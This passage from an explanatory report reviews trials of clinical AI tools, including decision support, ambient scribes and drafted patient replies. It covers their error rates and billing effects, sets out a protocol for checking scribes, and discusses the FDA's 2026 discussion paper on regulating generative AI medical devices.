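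Trials can be smaller where serious outcomes are common. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of an AI program, not a language model, that reads heart tracings and warns the physician if a patient is at high risk of death. Researchers randomised 15,965 hospital patients individually, and 3.6% of those in the warning group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction was mainly among patients the program had classed as high risk. Death in this trial was about ten times as common as death or admission among the Kenyan patients, and the warning was about a danger the physician could act on at once. Researchers could run the same kind of trial on a language model that advises on patients in hospital.

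### Other trials with real patients

Few of the other randomised trials of language models have measured patients' health at all. The table gives the main outcome of each.

| Trial | Whom researchers randomised | Main outcome | With the tool | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Boussina and colleagues | 66 emergency physicians | Sepsis care that met the federal standard | 82.9% | 70.1% |
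| Tao and colleagues | Hospital outpatients | Length of the specialist consultation | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Community residents | Awareness of own health needs, out of 5 | 2.95 (with videos) | 2.34 (chatbot only) |
| Tan and colleagues | Users of a health app | Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |

Of the four trials besides the Kenyan one, the San Diego trial came closest to measuring patients' health, because it also counted deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care. It found no significant difference in either, but with 301 patients it was very unlikely to detect one. Most of the improvement on the federal standard came from one item, a large dose of fluid. The standard lets physicians give less if they document a reason, such as heart failure, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may explain much of the gain.

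One of the three reviewers who judged compliance in San Diego also telephoned physicians in the tool group to discuss cases that had fallen short, so the reviewers were not all independent of the feedback either. Clinical Trials Arena attributes the system to the company Clariyon, whose chief medical officer, Mike McCurdy, appears to be one of the paper's authors.

In the Chinese hospital trial, specialists spent about 1.3 minutes less on each consultation but 11 seconds more on the report. Patients first spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their visits took longer. That may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital. But the trial followed patients only until they left the room, so it can't show whether the shorter consultations missed anything.

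Trials with written cases are much easier to run. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, each of the 244 completed cases produced a score. In the Kenyan trial, 98 of every 100 patients in each group recovered without a recorded failure, so most patients added almost no information about the difference between the groups.

The easier method of testing clinicians on set cases can also produce more hopeful results. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, 92 clinicians worked through five complex cases. Those with GPT-4 made better decisions about diagnosis and management, according to NEJM Clinician. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that they also spent longer on each case. An officer at Penda, where the team may see five or six patients an hour, has little extra time.

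## Evaluating note-writing and message-drafting tools

Hospitals buy ambient scribes and tools that draft replies to patients mainly to save clinicians time. Researchers have tested scribes in several randomised trials, but they measured clinicians' time and well-being rather than patients' health.

### From conversation to note

An ambient scribe records the consultation through a phone or microphone. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a language model rewrites the text as a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it. With ordinary dictation, the clinician chooses the words and the software only writes them down. A scribe also has to interpret the conversation, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out, so it can make more kinds of mistakes.

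Some errors come from misheard speech. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch drafts in which pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient was having no fun. Those errors are obvious, but a missing "not" is harder to spot. A physician interviewed for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* had often seen "I did not" become a statement that the patient did.

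An AI scribe can leave out something the patient mentioned. Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes miss examination findings that the clinician notices but doesn't say aloud. Topaz added that the model tends to fill gaps with plausible language, which makes omissions harder to see. Scribes can also invent details, such as extra people in the consulting room.

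In other cases, the tool records the words correctly but makes a wrong inference from them. After one heart patient talked about cancer treatment, the tool's draft for the cardiologist included advice to continue chemotherapy.

### Time and burnout

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Lukac and colleagues, reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or write notes as usual.

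*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin. The trial, like the one at UCLA, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Every practitioner eventually received a scribe made by Abridge, but three groups started at different times, in random order. A newer trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), gave each clinician two products in turn.

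The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), wasn't randomised. It compared clinicians at five US academic centres who received a scribe with colleagues who didn't.

| Study | Comparison | Time spent on notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 238 physicians: two scribes and usual practice | 9.5% less with Nabla; no clear change with DAX | Down 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
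| Afshar and Baumann | 66 practitioners, with and without a scribe | About 22 minutes less a day | Down 0.44 points, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 160 clinicians: two scribes, no usual practice | 3 minutes a day less with one product than with the other | Down with both |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 adopters and 6,772 others, not randomised | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of appointments | Not measured |

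The UCLA trial shows why a comparison group matters. Nabla's users cut their time per note by 41 seconds, but the control group also cut theirs, by 18 seconds, according to 24x7 Magazine. In a before-and-after study with no control group, all 41 seconds would have looked like the software's effect.

Physicians in the UCLA trial used the scribes in only about three visits in ten. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those visits, Nabla cut the time per scribed note by about a third. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a much larger reduction, 69.1%, in a simulation of primary care. The simulation compared scribes with manual notes, but many working clinicians already use shortcuts. In Wisconsin, 56 of the 66 practitioners had been using templates.

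*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a pilot in which physicians spent more time in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe (4.3 minutes) than with a human one (1.8 minutes).

Scribes have had less effect on work outside office hours. In Wisconsin this work fell by half an hour a day, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, some of which were artefacts of how they had processed the data. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change. Results also depend on when the work is measured. In a study of academic primary care that I.M. Matters (2025) summarised, after-hours work was 32.1% higher ten days after clinicians got the scribe and 41.7% lower by day 50.

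Time saved on notes doesn't necessarily shorten visits. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without, but total time per patient hardly changed. Clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 70% without it. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports modest time savings but longer notes, so some of the work may move to whoever reads the notes next.

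The reduction in exhaustion looks more impressive than the time saved. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. But clinicians rated their own exhaustion, and they knew whether they had the scribe. The Wisconsin trial also accepted only people willing to use a scribe, so some may have felt better simply because they got a tool they wanted. Since both trials with a comparison group found effects in the same direction, scribes probably do relieve some clinicians, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on burnout as limited and the evidence on time saved as weaker still.

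### How often the notes are wrong

Physicians in a UCLA trial used AI scribes for about 15,000 visits. They said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and they reported one mild adverse event. These reports can't include errors that nobody noticed.

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five acted primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the resulting notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50, while the AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3. The gap was also especially wide for visits with background noise or a speaker in a mask.

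The clinicians had no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. The raters also scored the scribes' drafts before anyone had corrected them. Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University told Federal Practitioner that researchers had not yet studied the edited notes that go into the chart. Hospitals can't use the results to choose a product, because contracts prevented the researchers from reporting on individual vendors.

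*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied drafts from real visits at the University of California, Davis. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with an error rated 4 or 5 |
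|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but inventions were about twice as likely to be serious. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed.

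The true rate of omissions may well be higher, because physicians checked their drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and couldn't notice that a detail was missing if they had forgotten it. Anderson's team tested five scribes in 2025 and found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. The products and cases differed, but such a large gap suggests that how people look for errors strongly affects how many they find.

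The vendor could supply editing data for 960 of the UC Davis notes, and physicians signed 14.9% of those without changing a word. If unedited drafts were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with one. The real number could be lower, since physicians may leave a draft unedited when it is correct, or higher, since a physician who corrects one sentence can miss another.

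In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. The average could be this high even if one note in twenty contained a dangerous error.

### Drafted replies to patients

A drafting tool sends the patient's message to a language model, usually with some information from the record. The draft reply appears beside the message, and the clinician can edit it, send it unchanged or start over. The clinician has no remembered conversation to check the draft against, as they would with a scribe's note. They may know the patient's problem only from a few hurried lines, and may have to open the record to find information the model didn't have.

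The review of real-world deployments by Artsi and colleagues describes a study in which clinicians used a fifth of the model's drafts and felt less burdened but saved no time. The model produced drafts for 75% of messages, so clinicians had many to read and reject. On a scale from −100 to 100 for whether users would recommend the tool, primary care pharmacists gave it 71 and primary care nurses gave it −60. Clinicians complained about the drafts' tone, length and relevance. At the University of California, San Diego, doctors spent more time on messages when they had drafts, according to MDedge's *AI in Medicine*.

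The time spent checking matters because some drafts are dangerous. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Shan Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts they assessed could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could lead to death. The harmful drafts usually failed to convey how urgently the patient needed care. Newer models would probably do better, but this kind of error is easy to miss because every sentence in the draft may be true.

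In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch such errors. Twenty primary-care physicians answered simulated patient messages with the help of drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited. They might have been more careful with real patients, though they would also have had more messages to answer. Automation bias is one likely cause of the missed errors, but physicians can't recognise some errors without checking the patient's record.

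### How a clerical error becomes a clinical one

Hospitals often treat these tools as administrative, since a scribe only writes down what happened and a drafting tool only proposes wording. This view often keeps them outside medical device rules, and it influences what researchers measure. The main outcome in the UCLA study was time spent writing notes, and in the Wisconsin study it was practitioners' well-being. The UCLA researchers want later studies to cover the quality, cost and experience of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

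Clinicians use notes to make decisions, so omissions can affect later care. At UC Davis, a physician noticed that one draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine. If the physician had missed this and signed the note, and the patient had seen a different doctor a month later and mentioned only being tired, the second doctor would have found no weight loss in the record. That doctor might have ordered a basic blood test and could have taken months longer to suspect cancer. A later investigation might not have found the cause of the delay either, because the first note would have looked complete.

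An invented fact can spread through a patient's record. If a note wrongly states that a patient has diabetes, a clinician may copy the diagnosis into the list of current problems, and software that checks prescriptions may then use it. If a summary repeats the diagnosis too, a reader may mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Summaries can also introduce new errors. A co-founder of Mendel, a clinical AI company, told MDedge about summaries that stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies.

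Clinicians' own notes contain errors too, and an AI scribe may record things that a hurried doctor would have left out. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the notes clinicians sign with a scribe to the notes they sign without one. Until someone makes that comparison, a hospital can't assume that a scribe is clinically harmless. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that hard-to-detect mistakes in notes can lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

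### Billing and cost

A false diagnosis can also end up on a bill. In the United States, the fee for a visit depends partly on how complex it was, and insurers pay hospitals more for many stays if the record lists conditions besides the main one. A scribe that writes down every problem the patient mentions, or a coding tool that searches the record for billable diagnoses, can therefore increase the payment even if the care is the same.

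Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. Rotenstein and colleagues put it at $167 a month per clinician with a scribe, counting only visit fees at the rates paid by Medicare, the public insurer for older people. The same clinicians saw about half a patient more per week, or about two extra visits a month at roughly $79 each, which could explain most or all of the money. In the primary-care study that I.M. Matters summarised, financial productivity had risen by 12.1% after 50 days. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute found a gain of $1,004 a month per provider at one health system. The institute concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising the cost of care.

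The largest estimate covers hospitals' coding tools, not just scribes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US insurers, calculated that a sharp rise in patients recorded as having complex conditions added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). The association found no matching change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked the context needed to judge the tools' effect on quality, access or spending.

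The insurers suspect inflated coding. Companies that make billing tools blame the billing system, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The rise may also reflect fuller records. Unchanged treatment doesn't show which explanation is right, because a patient may really have mild anaemia after surgery and need no treatment for it. If nobody used to code such cases and software now does, the record becomes more accurate and the insurer pays more for the same care. The insurers' estimate also doesn't isolate AI's contribution to the rise.

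The Wisconsin trial offers some evidence that scribes improve records. Professional coders reviewed 6,110 notes and scored how well the billed diagnoses matched them, on a scale from 0 to 10. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87, and the others averaged 5.94. But the coders checked the billed diagnoses only against the notes, so if a scribe invented a diagnosis and the clinician billed for it, the two would still match. A better test would compare the billed diagnoses with recordings and laboratory results, for visits with and without a scribe.

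Whether a scribe saves money also depends on whose costs are counted. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35 as ambient AI spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million. The health system keeps that saving, while insurers and patients pay for any increase in billing.

### A protocol for checking a scribe

A hospital can adapt the UC Davis method, in which physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in a survey about each note. The main change is to check notes against recordings, so that the count of omissions doesn't depend on the physician's memory.

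1. Draw a random sample of visits and obtain the patients' consent to keep the recordings. Add extra visits with background noise, masks, interpreters or several speakers, and report those separately.
2. Have a clinician who wasn't at the visit listen to the recording and list what the note should contain before reading the draft. Ask the treating clinician to add any examination findings that nobody said aloud.
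3. Compare the list with both the draft and the signed note. Count omissions, inventions, statements attributed to the wrong person and wrong inferences separately.
4. Grade each error by the harm it could do if it stayed in the record. Have a second clinician grade some of the same notes independently, to show how far the grades depend on the grader.
5. Measure the time clinicians spend editing, their total time on notes (including evenings) and the length of the notes.
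6. Check the billed diagnoses against the recording and the test results.
7. Repeat all of this for visits without the scribe, ideally by letting clinicians start using it in random order.

If 5% of notes contain a serious error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such note, but it is too small to estimate the error rate well. With 300 notes, the hospital could estimate a 5% rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. At 20 minutes a visit, the recordings would take 100 hours to play, which is a modest amount of time for checking a tool that may write thousands of notes a month.

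Vendors can easily supply the share of words that clinicians change in drafts, but the hospital should interpret it carefully. At UC Davis, the average ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. A low figure may mean that the drafts are good or that the physician has stopped reading them. The hospital can tell which by checking the signed notes for errors.

To evaluate drafted replies, reviewers need the patient's message and record instead of a recording. Before reading the draft, they should write down how urgently the patient needs care. They should then check the reply the clinician sent. If the hospital also plants errors to test its staff, it should use a simulated inbox so that no patient receives the reply.

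## The evidence regulators ask for before deployment

A hospital that checks its scribe this way usually does so by choice. A maker usually has to show a regulator evidence before selling a clinical language model only if the law treats the tool as a medical device, and many scribes and drafting tools are not treated as such. For tools that are, one way to judge the rules, based on Kostick-Quenet and Gerke's argument, is by whether they require evidence of how a tool performs with its intended users.

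### When a tool is a medical device

In the United States, the evidence regulators ask for depends mainly on a product's intended use. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't regulate software merely because it includes AI. The same model can therefore be used in both a medical device and an ordinary office program.

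In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

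The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its current guidance, revised in January 2026. Among other things, the agency considers whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In a change from the 2022 version that matters for language models, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

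The wording of a tool's answers can determine whether it counts as a medical device. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant how to treat a patient with a newly diagnosed irregular heartbeat. One product lists the drugs that a guideline recommends, quotes the relevant passages and points out the kidney result that affects the choice. This product has a good claim to the exemption. A second product uses the same model but replies only "Start this drug today", with a dose and no sources. It is probably a device, because the doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendation.

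Intended use can also determine whether software counts as a device. A scribe that writes up what doctor and patient said generally does not. If its maker adds a feature that suggests diagnoses nobody mentioned, the scribe gives decision support and must meet the four conditions to avoid being classed as a device. If the feature analyzes the patient's cough for signs of pneumonia, it will probably fail the first condition. If the maker sends the suggestions to patients through an app, the feature fails the third, however good the sources are.

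The law's fourth condition requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The maker doesn't have to show that doctors do review it, or that they catch mistakes when they try. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had first been right usually gave up their answer if a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. A tool can therefore be exempt from device review even though its citations make some errors more persuasive.

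Makers have an incentive to keep their tools outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on administrative tools or on following established guidelines. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises them to reconsider the decision to stay outside regulation, especially for documentation tools that also generate clinical content.

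After the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product with a language model that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In UpDoc, the model handles the conversation with the patient, while a fixed protocol determines what happens. The two accounts may simply use different definitions, because the FDA counts a device as generative only if generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality".

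### The FDA's two scales of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that it proposes no change in the rules, doesn't tell makers what evidence to submit, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The paper also doesn't settle which tools are devices. Covington thinks this omission will matter a great deal to developers (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

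The FDA starts from the premise that ordinary software testing may not work for these products. Testers usually try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs, but a tool that accepts any question in any words may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to work (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The FDA would first rate each function of a device on two scales. The activity scale runs from information that points to no particular action, to information that directs an action, to actions under a professional's supervision, to fully autonomous actions. A score for the risk of future heart disease belongs at the low end, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is higher because it directs an action. The consequence scale measures how much harm a wrong output could do to someone who relies on it, from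 limited to severe.

Both scales are needed because a system's independence alone is a poor measure of its risk. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only provides information can also be high-risk. According to Innolitics, the FDA rates advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk, but advice about adjusting insulin or going to hospital with chest pain as high risk.

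Several details address ways that makers might understate the risk:

- Directiveness is a matter of degree. A specific, personal answer can direct a patient even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that.
- A conversation can start with general facts and gradually turn into instructions, so the FDA is considering how to judge realistic conversations from beginning to end.
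- Patients may be less able than professionals to recognise a wrong answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist. Either could raise the risk of the same output.
- Sending everyone to the emergency department is also a failure, since it causes unnecessary care and worry and may teach people to ignore the tool.

AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trials, is a useful example, although the FDA has no authority over clinics in Nairobi. Small changes to the software would move it along the activity scale.

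| Position on the activity scale | What AI Consult would have to do |
|---|---|
| Information, non-directive | Display only the chance that the diagnosis is wrong |
| Information, directing action | Tell the clinical officer what to change, as its red alerts do now |
| Action under supervision | Enter a new prescription for the officer to approve |
| Fully autonomous action | Send the prescription to the pharmacy by itself |

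AI Consult directs action, but it is harder to place on the consequence scale because it comments on every kind of visit. A wrong alert about a cold does little damage, while a green rating for a baby with an undiagnosed heart defect could contribute to a death. A cautious reviewer would go by the serious cases and place the tool near the severe end, especially because its users are generalists with three years' training.

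A maker still couldn't tell from the grid whether it needs to run a trial. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The proposed evaluation is loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, with an examination followed by supervised practice. In both stages, testers would evaluate the "final user-facing device", as Eglovitch quotes the paper, and not just the underlying language model. This is sensible because the instructions and retrieved documents given to a model can change its answers as much as replacing the model would.

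The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarking, the first stage, could cover. It would choose among them according to a device's use and risk. Three safety elements cover whether the device recognises an emergency in time, stays within its intended scope when users push it further, and indicates when it is uncertain. Four concern clinical proficiency, including dose calculations and the questions the device asks before reaching a conclusion. Two cover whether answers stay consistent when someone rephrases the question and whether the device works equally well for people with different accents, backgrounds and levels of literacy. The last applies to systems that carry out several steps by themselves.

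Device makers would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever judges the answers, whether human experts or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. A benchmark in which DeepSeek-R1 grades a version of the same model would presumably not meet that standard.

The FDA accepts that a benchmark may not show how a device performs in real care. The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column of the table applies Kostick-Quenet and Gerke's question to each method.

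| Method | What happens | Does it show what intended users do with the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device processes live cases, and staff don't see the output | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Partly, if real clinicians operate the device; actors can't stand in for people who are ill |
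| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Not necessarily, because judging an answer is different from acting on it |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow current patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes, if the device's users can see and act on its output |

A device could therefore complete both stages without anyone measuring over-reliance. The benchmark elements include automation bias, under communication, but a benchmark can at best detect wording likely to encourage it. The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. That is reasonable for a tool whose errors do little harm, but not for one that directs treatment.

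The standard a device must meet is also unsettled. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". A device could pass one comparison and fail the other, since it might do better than the typical doctor in a busy clinic but worse than three specialists with time to confer. The median clinician is closer to what patients would otherwise get, but the maker would also have to measure that clinician's performance.

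Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz sees a gap at an earlier step, where makers normally write a specification of what the device must do and derive their pass marks from it. The FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product with such varied outputs. The general assistants in Chinese hospitals would raise the same difficulty.

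### Files on the underlying models

Many device makers build on a model from another company and know little about how that company trained it. The FDA asks whether model developers would voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on each model, which device makers could refer to in their applications. A file might describe the training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients and the developer's promises to announce updates. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to an arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule tells the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company.

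Filing wouldn't mean the model was approved for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Filing would also be voluntary, which is the weak point. The FDA itself mentions model developers' "limited incentive to disclose", and medicine is a small part of their business.

Updates are a harder problem, because the model's developer can change a device without the device maker's involvement. The FDA is considering several levels of control, from a note in the maker's quality records to approval in advance. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes when it first applies and can then make them without a new application. Hall Render says makers may struggle to describe changes to a generative model so far ahead.

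After changing a model, its maker could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the scores. This would show if the model had become worse at calculating doses, but it would miss an update that is just as accurate and still changes how nurses respond, like the earlier alert that Gerke and colleagues worried about.

### Less evidence before sale in return for more after it

The most consequential question is "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. The FDA names three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and checking whether performance declines as patients, data or models change.

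Innolitics argues most enthusiastically for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. It says that a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and that a small company has to pay for the study before earning anything. Monitoring continues as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. Innolitics helps companies get devices through FDA review and has lobbied for this change since 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point that a study tests only one version is still sound, as trials of language models have shown.

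Relying on monitoring in place of a premarket study is only fair if monitoring can find what the study would have found, and the number of answers to review makes that difficult. Suppose 0.5% of a tool's answers contain a severe error and an update doubles the rate to 1%. By the formula used earlier for trials, clinicians would have to review about 4,700 answers from before the update and 4,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 100 answers a month, reviewing the second set alone would take nearly four years. Automatic screening could reduce the work by directing reviewers to suspicious answers, but somebody would have to test the screening software too.

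All three kinds of monitoring also examine the device's output, but none, as described, records whether clinicians followed wrong advice or what happened to their patients. If the FDA accepted such monitoring in place of a study with users, nobody would collect that evidence at any stage. A better arrangement would require makers of higher-risk tools to begin with a staged rollout in random order.

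The FDA is running a small pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

It is uncertain whether the FDA would go further. Lenz recalls that older FDA guidance also allowed postmarket data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in place of premarket evidence. If it accepted this for generative AI, makers of other devices might expect the same treatment.

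### What the comments disagree about

The FDA had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

One main dispute was over responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and still supports innovation. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* took a similar position in an earlier consultation. It suggested that the FDA require makers to monitor their products, from periodic retesting to continuous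 surveillance depending on the type of device. It also asked for the FDA's reporting form, which has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, to cover unstable algorithms and patients who differ from those in the training data.

Doctors have good reason to want makers to evaluate their models, since doctors can't inspect a model and each sees only a few of its mistakes. But a maker can't see from its own offices how a hospital uses the model on night shifts. Gathering evidence about intended users therefore takes both doctors and makers, and a rule that requires makers to evaluate their models has to give them access to the places where people use them.

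In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the FDA using the two scales to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes letting them become a new de facto classification system. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two manufacturers could currently place the same product differently on the scales. It also warns that abrupt jumps in the requirements would tempt companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk.

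The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would also drop the idea of general "competency" and have each device tested on the specific tasks its maker intends it for. On this point, industry's view is close to that of Kostick-Quenet and Gerke. An overall score can hide a dangerous weakness at one task, and the word "competency" may suggest that a device has a human doctor's breadth of judgment.

The federation's objection to treating tools for patients as riskier from the outset is less convincing. The federation is right that notes to discuss at the next appointment are less dangerous than advice to change a dose tonight. But in the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using language models did far worse than the models did alone. Regulators could reasonably require a maker that wants its patient tool treated as low risk to show that patients use it well.

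Patient advocates want the FDA to look beyond products marketed as medical. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. MedTech Dive also reported that Cordovano, a patient speaker at a 2024 FDA advisory meeting, said patients are end users too and should be able to give structured feedback. Patients can hardly report a tool's mistakes if they don't know it is involved, and Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI played a part in their care.

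Researchers have welcomed the attention to monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience is "not always happening". After the 2024 meeting, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

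*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA was still planning its policy in early November. Formal guidance could take months or years. As a comparison, Covington points to the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices, published in 2019. It led to an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions, and the first company to bring it a language model that advises on treatment may set the standard for the rest.

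### The European Union

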